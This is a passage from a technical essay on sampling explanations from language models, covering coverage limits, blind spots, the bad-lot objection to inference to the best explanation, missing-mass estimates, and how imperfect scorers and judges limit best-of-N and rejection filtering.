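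Karouzos and colleagues tested whether training reduces diversity only by removing errors. If it did, correct responses would stay as varied as before, so they measured diversity again among correct responses only, on tasks with checkable answers. Correct responses becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The rest of the loss came from removing errors. The study doesn't show whether the solutions that became rarer were better or worse explanations than those that remained.

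A loss of variety can reverse the ranking of two models when they get more tries. On HumanEval, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 solved 87.7% of problems in one try and the direct version 81.2%. With sixteen tries, the direct version solved 98.2% and the reasoning version 95.7%. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of sixteen answers was less accurate than taking a single answer for every model, because a model's answers tended to agree on the misconception the question was designed to test.

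### Why average success rates mislead

Using a model's average success rate as p in the coverage formula gives too high a figure whenever some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on half of the questions and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 25%, for which the formula gives a coverage of 94% in ten tries. The true figure is about 50%, because extra tries don't help on questions the model can't answer.

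In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this error for final answers on 128 competition mathematics problems, using samples that other researchers released in 2024. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, old model, solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. Based on the measured success rate for each problem, ten tries would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

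A right answer that the model almost never produces can still turn up with enough tries. With thousands of tries per problem, coverage reached 98%, so nearly all of the 44 problems had some small chance of a right answer, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

A second model often fails on the same questions. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a Google model, across 128 problems. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, splitting the draws between the models would have raised coverage by about 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

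Software repair shows a similar pattern across many more systems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, with hidden tests that check each repair. All 175 submitted systems failed on the same 26 issues, and 67 issues were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. Some may be unsolvable because their tests are faulty, but many of the rest are probably hard for most systems.

These results suggest that, for explanations, a confidence method can work well on average and still fail on particular questions. If good explanations are as unevenly spread across questions as right answers are, Becker and Soatto's five draws will be more than enough for some questions and far too few for others. Nobody appears to have measured this spread for explanation quality.

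### When best-of-N can succeed

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, worked out how much probability a model must give to good responses for best-of-N to succeed. They compare the generator π̂ with an ideal model π. Pick a question x at random, draw a response y from the ideal model, and divide its probability under the ideal model by its probability under the generator. The coverage profile is the chance that this ratio is at least N:

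Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ].

It measures how often the ideal model gives a response that the generator is at least N times less likely to give. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

Chen and colleagues proved two results about the shortfall, which is the ideal model's expected reward minus that of best-of-N. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

- **Good coverage is sufficient.** If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), the shortfall is at most Cov_M + ε.
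- **Good coverage is necessary for some rewards.** For any generator, ideal model and N of at least 2, one can define a reward for which the shortfall is at least half of Cov_2N.

Suppose that each kind in the example is a single response and that the ideal model always gives kind D. The ratio is 1/0.0001 = 10,000, so Cov_M is 1 for every M up to 10,000 and 0 above that. With ε = 0.05, the first result guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after about 60,000 draws. That is enough draws, but twice the 30,000 given by the exact formula. The second result implies that if only D can earn the reward, the shortfall is at least 0.5 with 5,000 draws or fewer. The exact shortfall at 5,000 draws is 0.61.

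The necessity result holds only for some rewards. If C also earned the full reward, about thirty draws would be enough, even though Cov_M would be the same. Both results also assume that best-of-N selects using the true reward, with no scorer error. Since nobody knows the ideal distribution over explanations, we can't calculate the profile for a real generator.

A model can also get better at predicting text while its coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues showed this with small models trained to find paths through graphs. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the problems and the opposite rule in the other 10%, but the models could not tell which rule applied. Late in training, their average prediction kept improving, but their coverage declined because they gave less and less probability to the rarer rule. A type of explanation that is rare in the training text could lose probability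 in the same way, though this artificial task involved no ordinary language.

### Blind spots and recognition

The coverage formula approaches 100% for any p above zero, but some questions may have a p of exactly zero. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, let the probability of a good draw, q, vary from case to case. The probability that k draws all miss is then

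E[(1 − q)^k] = B + R_k,

where E means the average over cases. B is the probability that q is zero, and R_k is the contribution of the cases in which a good draw was possible but did not occur. As k grows, R_k shrinks towards zero and B stays the same. The paper calls B the blind-spot floor. In practice, a blind spot also includes any case in which the probability is too small for a realistic number of draws.

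The paper distinguishes coverage from identifiability, which is whether the available evidence allows a selector to recognise a good candidate. Coverage does not guarantee identifiability. Suppose that 99 of 100 possible candidates are good and the generator is equally likely to produce any of the 100. Coverage is then 99% with a single draw, but a selector with no information about which candidate is bad can do no better than chance at telling it from the others, however many draws it sees.

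Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured both on SWE-bench Verified, so the results concern working repairs, not explanations. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the issues in one try. With eight tries, at least one repair worked for 79.0% of the issues, so a perfect selector would have reached that score. Their selector, which used a language model to reject weak repairs and then compare the rest in pairs, reached 76.4%, recovering 78% of the possible gain over one try.

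For 89% of the issues that the system still missed, none of the eight repairs worked, so no selector could have helped. Increasing the number of tries to sixteen raised the share of issues that a perfect selector could solve from 79.0% to 79.2%, or one more issue out of 500. When the first eight tries had missed an issue, eight more had about a 1% chance of success on average. As Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out, this does not establish that q is zero for those issues. On Iyengar's mathematics problems, thousands of tries helped a lot.

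Recognizing a correct repair can be the larger problem with a different model. When Qwen3.6-27B generated eight repairs for each issue, a perfect selector would have solved 79.2% of the issues, but the actual selector solved only 67.0%. Giving the selector the surrounding code raised this to 69.6% with the same repairs.

### Right answers with poor explanations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from counting correct final answers or working repairs. A correct answer can come with a poor explanation, and this becomes more likely with more tries. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,024 tries. Coverage measured by final answers can therefore be much higher than coverage of good explanations.

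Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A smaller language model judged the reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

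One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up as K, the number of samples per problem, increased. But the trained version stayed ahead on two years of AIME problems, up to K = 1,024, when the reasoning also had to be correct. The researchers read solutions themselves and confirmed that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning.

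The measure depends on how well its judge detects faulty reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 solutions with correct answers and changed one number in the middle of each. Three judge models, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, accepted the altered solutions about as often as the originals, at rates of 92–98%. A lenient reader might treat such a small edit as a slip. But two of the judges also accepted more solutions when a wrong final answer appeared consistently throughout the reasoning than when it appeared only at the end, which suggests that they mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

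Requiring approved reasoning also makes less difference for newer models. It lowered coverage in 64 tries by an average of 19.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The newer models may reason better, but they also tend to produce dozens of correct answers to each problem they can solve, and the judge has to approve only one. Since the judges miss errors, the smaller drop is weak evidence that good explanations have become easy to sample.

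Missing steps are especially hard to detect because judges may fill them in themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, includes a solution that concludes that something is "controlled" without citing the rule that allows this. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. Judges with this habit could not reliably tell kind C from kind D. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with judging whole proofs. The cheaper judges it tested were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models. The paper also cites evidence that the strongest models judge proofs well but cost too much for a large benchmark.

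Formal proofs avoid this problem, because a computer program checks every step and accepts a proof only if the whole argument is valid. Sunkaraneni and colleagues included a set of hard theorems that required formal proofs. A single try proved 19.5% of them, their selector reached 25.0%, and a perfect selector would have reached 32.3%, so the sample contained no valid proof for about two thirds of the theorems. Of these measurements, this one comes closest to the coverage of good explanations, although a formal proof can be valid without helping a reader understand why the theorem is true.

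## What a sample reveals about the explanations it lacks

The weights in reweighting add up to 1 over the sample, so no weight is left for explanations that the model could have written but didn't. In the earlier example with five draws, the right option got a confidence of 0.70 and the other options shared the remaining 0.30.

Every average over a sample works this way. A pollster who calls a thousand voters assumes that the rest would answer in about the same proportions, which is reasonable if the calls are random. The assumption fails when the unsampled explanations would argue for something different. Let c be the confidence based on the kinds of explanation in the sample, and let m be the share of the full distribution that belongs to other kinds. Those other kinds might support an option completely or not at all, so the confidence over all explanations lies between

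(1 − m)c and (1 − m)c + m.

With c = 0.70, the range is 0.63 to 0.73 when m = 0.1 and 0.35 to 0.85 when m = 0.5, but reweighting gives 0.70 in both cases. Neither range includes chance error in c.

The gap matters more because Becker and Soatto's method is meant to base confidence in an answer partly on the lack of reasonable explanations for the other answers. Finding no such explanation in five draws is much weaker than showing that none exists.

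### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar gap in inference to the best explanation, also called abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule, which is to start with some evidence and a list of candidate explanations, and infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true. In the nineteenth century, for example, two astronomers proposed that an undiscovered planet best explained why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and observers soon found Neptune.

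In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation only compares explanations that someone has already proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Believing an explanation means thinking it more likely true than false, and being better than a few rivals doesn't show that it is.

*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén, 2017) adapts an example from van Fraassen. You hear scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. You think of three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are hallucinating and losing your memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is still very improbable, and you haven't thought of the more probable explanation that there is a mouse.

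Adding "none of the above" to the list guarantees that something on it is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this seldom helps because "none of the above" makes no definite predictions. It therefore ranks very low as an explanation, if one can rank it at all, even when it covers an excellent explanation that nobody has formulated. Reweighting would have the same problem with an extra entry for unsampled explanations, because nobody can work out a plausibility score, or a probability for each answer option, for text that nobody has seen.

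Van Fraassen argues that we may have no reason to think the true explanation is on the list. In *Exceeding our grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2006) argues that history gives us a positive reason to doubt that it is. Scientists have routinely failed to think of alternatives that later proved well confirmed, so similar alternatives to today's theories probably remain unconceived. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes these as at least as plausible, on present evidence, as our best theories in fundamental science. They threaten any argument that accepts one candidate because it rules out all the other known ones.

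### Replies to the objection

Some philosophers think the objection proves too much. According to Jonah Schupbach, whose argument Dellsén discusses at length, almost any form of inference gives bad results from bad inputs. For example, a valid deduction from false premises can reach a false conclusion, but people don't consider this a flaw in deduction.

Dellsén replies that the premises in the mouse example are true, since you did hear scratching and the prank is the best of the three explanations. A valid deduction can't go from true premises to a false conclusion, but here inference to the best explanation goes from true premises to a very improbable one. We also can't judge the rule by assuming that the list contains the truth. If we could, it would be good reasoning to trust a source's latest hypothesis because all its earlier ones had failed. I find this convincing. When we sample explanations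 from a model, the failure of the first four is likewise no reason to believe the fifth.

Peter Lipton, another defender of the rule, argued that people who rank theories reliably must have largely true background beliefs. Those beliefs came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking theories, so reliable rankers must also be good at proposing true theories. Dellsén answers that this argument confuses ranking theories by the evidence with ranking them by how close they are to the truth. People can rank theories correctly by the evidence while holding false background beliefs, because evidence can mislead. For example, geologists' evidence favoured fixed continents over continental drift until the 1950s or 1960s. Ranking theories by closeness to the truth would require sound background beliefs, but scientists can't reliably rank them that way when their evidence is poor.

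Language models can be good at ranking explanations without being good at generating the best ones. In the example with kinds A to D, the scorer ranks all four correctly, but the generator writes the best kind once in ten thousand draws.

Shaffer (2021) offers a more modest defence in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*. Only an ideal reasoner could consider every logically possible explanation, so it is rational for the rest of us to provisionally accept the best one formulated so far. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, objects that this kind of acceptance falls short of belief. Fresnel's wave theory was the best available account of light in the 1820s and 1830s and deserved close attention, but it left some results unexplained, and physicists had good reason not to believe it yet. Dellsén likewise suggests treating the best available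 explanation as a working hypothesis that guides further investigation.

A doctor could sensibly use a sampled explanation as a lead to follow up. That use doesn't justify a method that outputs a confidence in an answer, because confidence is a degree of belief.

One could also require the winning explanation to be good enough in absolute terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough". A plausibility score could supply a rough one, but reweighting discards the score's absolute level when it divides by the total.

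### Davey's rule and sampling

Davey accepts that the textbook rule fails and proposes a stricter one. In his first example, he wakes to a mess in the kitchen he shares with two roommates. He is angry with one of them and immediately concludes that this roommate made it, without considering that the other is just as likely to have done so. Davey points out that requiring a minimum number of candidate explanations wouldn't fix this, since an angry person could think of seven and still miss the obvious one. A rule that requires five or fifty samples from a language model has the same problem.

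Davey therefore requires a justified belief that the explanation is the best of all those *easily available*, including any that a calmer look or a question to an expert would bring up. Because this isn't enough, the final rule also requires a justified belief that the explanation would remain the best if inquiry freely continued. Suppose someone searches a large, unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot by day and night, in summer and winter, and finds nothing. The best easily available explanation may be that no Bigfoot lives there. But if the searcher knows very little about the forest and its animals, later discoveries could easily make another explanation just as good.

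Of these replies, this one seems to apply best to sampling from a model. None of these philosophers discusses language models, so the application is an inference. The easily available explanations would be the kinds the model produces in a practical number of draws, and new draws can test whether the best one so far remains the best.

Fresh draws are a much poorer test of whether the current best explanation would survive free inquiry. Davey imagines a dictator who bans research, so that the current best explanation stays on top only because nobody can look for a better one. This is why the rule says "freely". Similarly, if a generator has a blind spot, its best explanation can survive any number of draws because the generator can't write a better one. Checking for this requires a different source of explanations, such as another model or a person, or a test of the conclusion itself.

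Such a test can rule out explanations that nobody has thought of. Davey borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of a severe test, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. In one of Mayo's examples, a single test in a murder investigation rules out every suspect over six feet tall, so nobody has to examine them one by one. Similarly, substituting x = 5 into 2x + 5 = 15 shows that no argument for a different answer can be sound, whether or not that argument was in the sample.

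The substitution also shows, without any explanation, that the answer is right. Davey concedes that, more generally, evidence strong enough to satisfy the stricter rule might support the conclusion directly, which would make the inference from explanations redundant. For a legal argument or a diagnosis, there is often no test like the substitution, and we have only the sample.

### When none of the draws is good

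Suppose that someone draws n explanations, checks them all and finds no good one. As in the coverage formula, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single draw is good. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If p were above this bound, n misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

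| Draws without a good explanation | 95% upper bound on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Five bad draws are therefore weak evidence that the generator can't write a good explanation, because it could still write one nearly half the time. Even after 128 bad draws, the upper bound on its success rate is 2.3%, and at that rate another 128 draws would have a 95% chance of producing a good explanation.

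The bound on p depends on the checker. The data limit how often an explanation is both good and recognised as good, so if the checker recognises only half of the good explanations, the bound on p doubles to about 4.6% for 128 draws. If the checker never recognises a certain kind of good explanation, the sample gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

Among questions with no success in 128 draws, the share with a p below 2.3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends on the whole collection of questions. If many questions in the collection have a p just above 2.3%, a good number of them will fail all 128 draws by bad luck.

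### Drawing again

Drawing a second sample directly tests how much a failed first sample proves. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) did this for final answers to hard mathematics problems. They drew 128 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, and set aside 1,000 problems for which every answer was wrong. In 128 fresh attempts at each of these problems, the model solved 19.0% of them at least once.

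To check that this wasn't a lucky batch, they drew another 1,280 answers per problem, in ten batches of 128. The batches solved about 19.5% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. On a separate 1,382 problems, chosen in the same way from an olympiad-level set, a batch of 128 answers per problem solved 11.3%.

A problem with success probability p goes unsolved in the first round with probability (1 − p)^128, and a fresh round solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^128. The chance that both happen is greatest, at 25%, when p is about 0.5%. After one round, such a problem looks impossible about half the time. On the 1,000 problems, a fresh draw was right 0.23% of the time on average, or about once in 430.

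When success is this rare, even occasional grading errors matter. The same Qwen model graded each answer by comparing it with the known correct one. If it passed one wrong answer in a thousand at random, 12% of unsolvable problems would appear solved after 128 draws. Comparing two answers is easy, so the real error rate may be much lower, but part of the 19% could be grading error.

The results don't measure how often a fresh sample would contain a good explanation. Some right answers come from flawed reasoning, so the figure for explanations could well be below 19%. A re-draw test for explanations would require someone to judge the reasoning in 128,000 draws (128 for each of 1,000 questions).

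A test like this gives a model a track record like the one Stanford finds in the history of science, although Stanford doesn't make this comparison. If new draws regularly produce explanations that earlier samples missed, the next sample is probably incomplete too. The record has to come from similar questions. In the software-repair results described earlier, eight more tries after eight failures had only about a 1% chance of success.

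A failed sample is also weak evidence about other models or prompts. Llama-3.3-70B, from a different developer, solved 26.2% of the same 1,000 problems in 128 draws and got 6.2% of its single answers right. The original Qwen model solved 39.2% when a second model supplied hints. The bound on p applies only to the generator, prompt and sampling settings used.

### Missing mass

The 3/n bound applies when nothing good has turned up. More often, the sample contains some decent explanations, and one wants to know how much of the generator's output it has failed to represent. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of explanation that haven't yet appeared. It is the m in the range at the start of this section, for a plain average. (With reweighting, the share of the unseen kinds can be somewhat larger or smaller, depending on their scores.)

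I. J. Good published a remarkably simple estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

We can see why the estimate works by removing one draw from the sample and checking whether any other draw is of the same kind. If none is, the removed draw would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The estimate is the share of draws that would have been new in this way, which is a good guide to how often the next draw will be of a new kind.

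In a sample of three As, one B and one C, two kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4. The true missing mass is 0.0001, since only kind D is absent. Over many samples of five, the estimate averages 0.15 and the true missing mass averages 0.12, but five draws are too few to make any one estimate reliable.

The estimate also depends on which explanations we count as the same kind. It is close to 1 if every exact wording is its own kind, because nearly every draw is then unique, and usually near 0 if all explanations for the same answer form one kind. Kinds C and D make the same main argument and differ by one step, so a program that groups texts by overall similarity might well put them together. A D drawn after a C would then not count as new.

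Measured variety depends heavily on this choice. Labiad and colleagues estimated that ordinary repeated sampling produced about 50 effectively different lines of reasoning per problem. Their measure has a setting for how similar two texts must be to count as alike, and they chose the value that best separated the methods they were comparing. Requiring closer similarity would push the count towards the number of texts, and requiring less would push it towards 1. Karouzos and colleagues, using other models and a different measure, found fewer than two distinct meanings in sixteen solutions to mathematics problems.

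Even with perfect grouping and a large sample, a low missing mass doesn't mean the best explanation has appeared. After 1,000 draws in the example, kinds A, B and C have all turned up many times. D is unseen with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90, and the missing mass is then only 0.0001. The Good-Turing estimate is 0 in about 91% of such samples. In the other 9%, D has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0.001 even though the true missing mass is 0.

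Missing mass measures how probable the unsampled explanations are, not how good they are. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the sample. If the aim is to average over the explanations the generator tends to write, a missing mass of 0.0001 can shift the confidence by at most 0.0001, so D hardly matters. If the aim is to find the best explanation, D is the one to find, and the low missing mass gives no assurance that the sample includes it.

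A different calculation takes scores into account. Suppose someone has drawn n explanations and plans to draw k more in the same way. Before anyone looks at the scores, the top-scoring explanation is equally likely to be in any position among the n + k draws. The chance that one of the new draws outscores all of the first n is therefore at most k/(n + k), and lower if ties are common. A sixth draw has at most a 1 in 6 chance of beating the first five (about 8% in the example), and doubling any sample has at most a 50% chance of improving its best score.

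This holds for any generator and any scorer, but it doesn't show how large the improvement would be. After 1,000 draws without a D, another 1,000 have about a 10% chance of producing one. If one appeared, the score would rise only from 0.9 to 0.98, even if the argument doesn't work without the extra step in D.

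## Accepting or rejecting explanations by score, and what it costs

Reweighting works with a sample of fixed size. A developer could instead keep drawing explanations until enough have passed a test of quality. Becker and Soatto suggested an accept-reject filter of this kind, which uses the entailment probability to accept or reject each explanation as it arrives. They did not specify the acceptance rule, and the results depend heavily on it. In the example with kinds A to D, one natural rule gives the same result as reweighting, while another isolates the best explanation but needs 10,000 draws on average to find it.

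### Three selection rules

Exact rejection sampling treats the score as a probability:

1. Draw an explanation e from the generator.
2. Get its score s(e) from the scorer.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Keep the explanation if the number is below s(e), and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the sample is large enough.

An explanation with a score of 0.3 therefore survives three times in ten.

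A fixed threshold changes only step 3. The filter keeps an explanation only if its score is at least t, a number chosen beforehand.

Best-of-N sampling draws N explanations and keeps the one with the highest score. Because N is fixed, the compute needed is known in advance. The method sets no minimum score, so it always returns an explanation, even when all N are poor.

Exact rejection has the same target distribution as reweighting. The probability that a draw is explanation e and is accepted is P(e | q) × s(e). Dividing this by the overall acceptance rate gives e's share of the accepted explanations, which is π(e) from the section on reweighting. In the example, the acceptance rate is the average score, 0.45, so each accepted explanation takes 1/0.45, or about 2.2, draws on average.

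| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average draws per explanation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Exact rejection | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 2.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 2.5 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Best of 5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Best of 30 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 30 |

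For averaging over explanations, reweighting works better than exact rejection. Out of 100 draws, exact rejection keeps about 45, all with equal weight, while reweighting keeps all 100, with an effective sample size of about 83. Because no score exceeds 1, reweighting never gives a smaller effective sample size than exact rejection in a large sample. The advantage of exact rejection is that it responds to the absolute level of the scores, whereas reweighting uses only their ratios. If every explanation scored 0.05, exact rejection would need 20 draws for each acceptance, which would alert the developer to a poor set of explanations.

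Rejection sampling can also target other distributions. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) gives the general method. To imitate a target distribution P using draws from another distribution Q, rejection sampling accepts each draw x with probability P(x) / (M × Q(x)), where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). The acceptance rate is then 1/M. If the target were the score alone, D would be the most common kind of explanation. Because the generator so rarely produces D, M would be about 3,500, and each accepted explanation would take about that many draws.

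A threshold removes some kinds of explanation but leaves the proportions among the remaining kinds unchanged. At 0.8, only C and D pass, and D is still one in a thousand of them. A threshold of 0.95 isolates D, but finding one still takes 10,000 draws, the same as without a filter. The filter only saves someone from reading the other 9,999 explanations.

None of these rules helps if the generator never writes D. Exact rejection and best-of-N would keep returning A, B or C, and a threshold of 0.95 would never accept anything. A threshold therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback for when nothing passes.

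### Counting scorer calls

Each draw takes one call to the generator and one to the scorer. Becker and Soatto's method makes 15 calls per question: five to write explanations, five to score them and five to get the answer distributions. If it used exact rejection to accept five explanations, it would have to write and score 11, for a total of about 27 calls. A threshold of 0.8 would raise the total to 105, and a threshold of 0.95 would raise it to about 100,000.

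These calls don't all take the same amount of compute. To get an entailment probability, the model reads the question and the explanation but only computes the probability of one word. A judge that reasons in writing before its verdict can produce as much text as the generator did. Iyengar, who studied how to divide a budget between generating and checking, counted a call to a language-model judge as one full generation and did not count running a program's tests.

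A filter that takes draws one by one is slower than best-of-N, which can generate all its draws at once, but it can stop early. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first program that passed the public tests used 5–25% less of the budget than taking a fixed number of draws, with about the same success rate.

### When the filter makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the scorer ranks every explanation correctly. A real filter sometimes keeps a bad explanation (a false acceptance) or discards a good one (a false rejection). Iyengar derived an exact formula for the combined effect of these errors when filtering candidate answers. It applies equally to explanations, because it only assumes that each candidate is either good or bad.

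As before, p is the probability that a draw is good. Let τ be the true acceptance rate, the share of good draws that the filter keeps, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of bad draws that it keeps. Then

a = τp

is the probability that a draw is both good and accepted, and

s = τp + f(1 − p)

is the probability that a draw is accepted at all. Suppose that someone makes N draws and picks one of the accepted explanations at random. The probability of ending up with a good one is

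S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted explanations that are good, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the filter accepts at least one explanation, and it approaches 1 as N grows. So a/s is the precision ceiling, the highest success rate the filter can reach with any number of draws. The formula also holds for taking the first accepted explanation, because the order of the draws is random.

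Suppose that 1% of explanations are good and the filter keeps 90% of those.

| False acceptance rate | Draws per acceptance | Precision ceiling | Success with 10 draws | With 100 draws | With 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 53 | 48% | 8% | 41% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 9% | 57% | 90% |

Because bad explanations outnumber good ones by 99 to 1, about eleven of every twelve that pass a filter with a 10% false acceptance rate are bad. The weakest filter also takes the fewest draws to accept something, so someone who expects good explanations to be rare should be suspicious of a filter that accepts one after nine draws.

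With ten draws, the three filters perform similarly because the sample usually contains no good explanations. Iyengar proved that a filter with false acceptances falls short of one without them by at most N × f, so a filter's weaknesses are hard to see with few draws and appear when the developer takes more.

The precision ceiling depends on the true acceptance rate τ and the false acceptance rate f only through the ratio f/τ, so halving τ lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f. In practice, false acceptances are usually the greater danger, because τ can't rise above 1 while f can easily be ten or a hundred times too large. If only D counts as good, then p is 0.0001. A filter with a τ of 0.9 then reaches a precision of 50% only if it accepts fewer than one in about 11,000 bad explanations. With an f of 1%, it would accept an explanation after 99 draws on average, and that explanation would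 be a D less than 1% of the time.

In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found the same imbalance in a related task, dividing a budget of attempts among many mathematics and programming problems. The method favoured problems that a similar model had solved before. With a perfect check on each answer, it raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. On the hard sets, where between 1% and 9% of attempts were right, the gain persisted when the check rejected 20% of right answers. It shrank by about 40% when the check accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost vanished at 5%. This is because an accepted answer ends work on that problem, even if the answer is wrong. If the check accepts 5% of wrong answers, a problem that the model can't solve has a 56% chance of ending with an accepted wrong answer within 16 attempts.

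A filter can also do harm when there are too few attempts to choose from. Iyengar used published attempts by a coding agent to repair real software issues, each scored by a language model that had read the repair. With one attempt per issue, submitting every repair resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only repairs that scored at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the filter threw out some working repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method uses a small sample of labelled attempts to pick a rule. It picked no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring repair resolved more issues than any of the thresholds tested.

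The right threshold also depends on the generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which are trained to score responses, to compare wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, the difference disappeared. The larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old threshold may therefore be using a weaker filter without knowing it.

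### Asking more judges

If one judge is unreliable, we can ask several and accept whatever the majority accepts, which works well when the judges make unrelated mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's final answers to MATH-500. The judges often made the same mistakes, and of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight.

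A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, respectively. Voting reinforces the verdict most judges give, so it is more likely than a single judge to accept a wrong answer that most judges accept.

Whether this lowers precision depends on which acceptance rate grows by the larger factor. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates with one call, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls. Extra calls lower the precision ceiling if

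F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁.

On MATH-500, the factor was 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for right ones, so the condition held. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The developer would have paid for eight extra calls per answer without any benefit.

The same procedure worked on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised it for right ones. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%, and success with 64 draws rose by 4.8 percentage points. A rise in false acceptances also doesn't settle by itself whether voting helps. In one of Iyengar's invented cases, voting raises the false acceptance rate from 47% to 60%, but precision improves because true acceptances rise from 60% to 100%.

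The ceilings on MATH-500 were high, averaging 72%, because the generator was often right. If only 1% of the draws for a question were good and the judge made errors at the average rates above, the ceiling would be 1.8%. This is only a rough estimate because real error rates vary with the question, but a judge that accepts half of all bad candidates helps very little when good ones are rare.

### Why more draws can make best-of-N worse

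With best-of-N, each extra draw is another chance for a bad explanation to get an undeserved high score. So best-of-N may not be safer than a threshold, even though a good explanation only has to outscore the other samples.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, analysed this for hard prompts, where the generator hardly ever writes an acceptable response. If every response is bad and the scorer wrongly passes 1% of them, taking the best of 32 produces a false acceptance 28% of the time, because one overrated response is enough.

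They tested this with a small Gemma model that wrote positive film reviews. A second model, trained on simulated human choices, scored the reviews. The simulated person could prefer one of two reviews or reject both, so the scorer learned an absolute standard, with scores above zero meaning acceptable. As N rose from 1 to 32, the number of winning reviews that scored above zero but were unacceptable rose from 104 to 210. The average true quality of the winners also improved, so anyone who watched only the average would have missed the problem. The counts may be unreliable, because the reported precision of 88% at N = 32 implies about 1,750 accepted reviews, while the paper describes 1,000 test prompts. Positive sentiment is also much easier to score than the soundness of an explanation.

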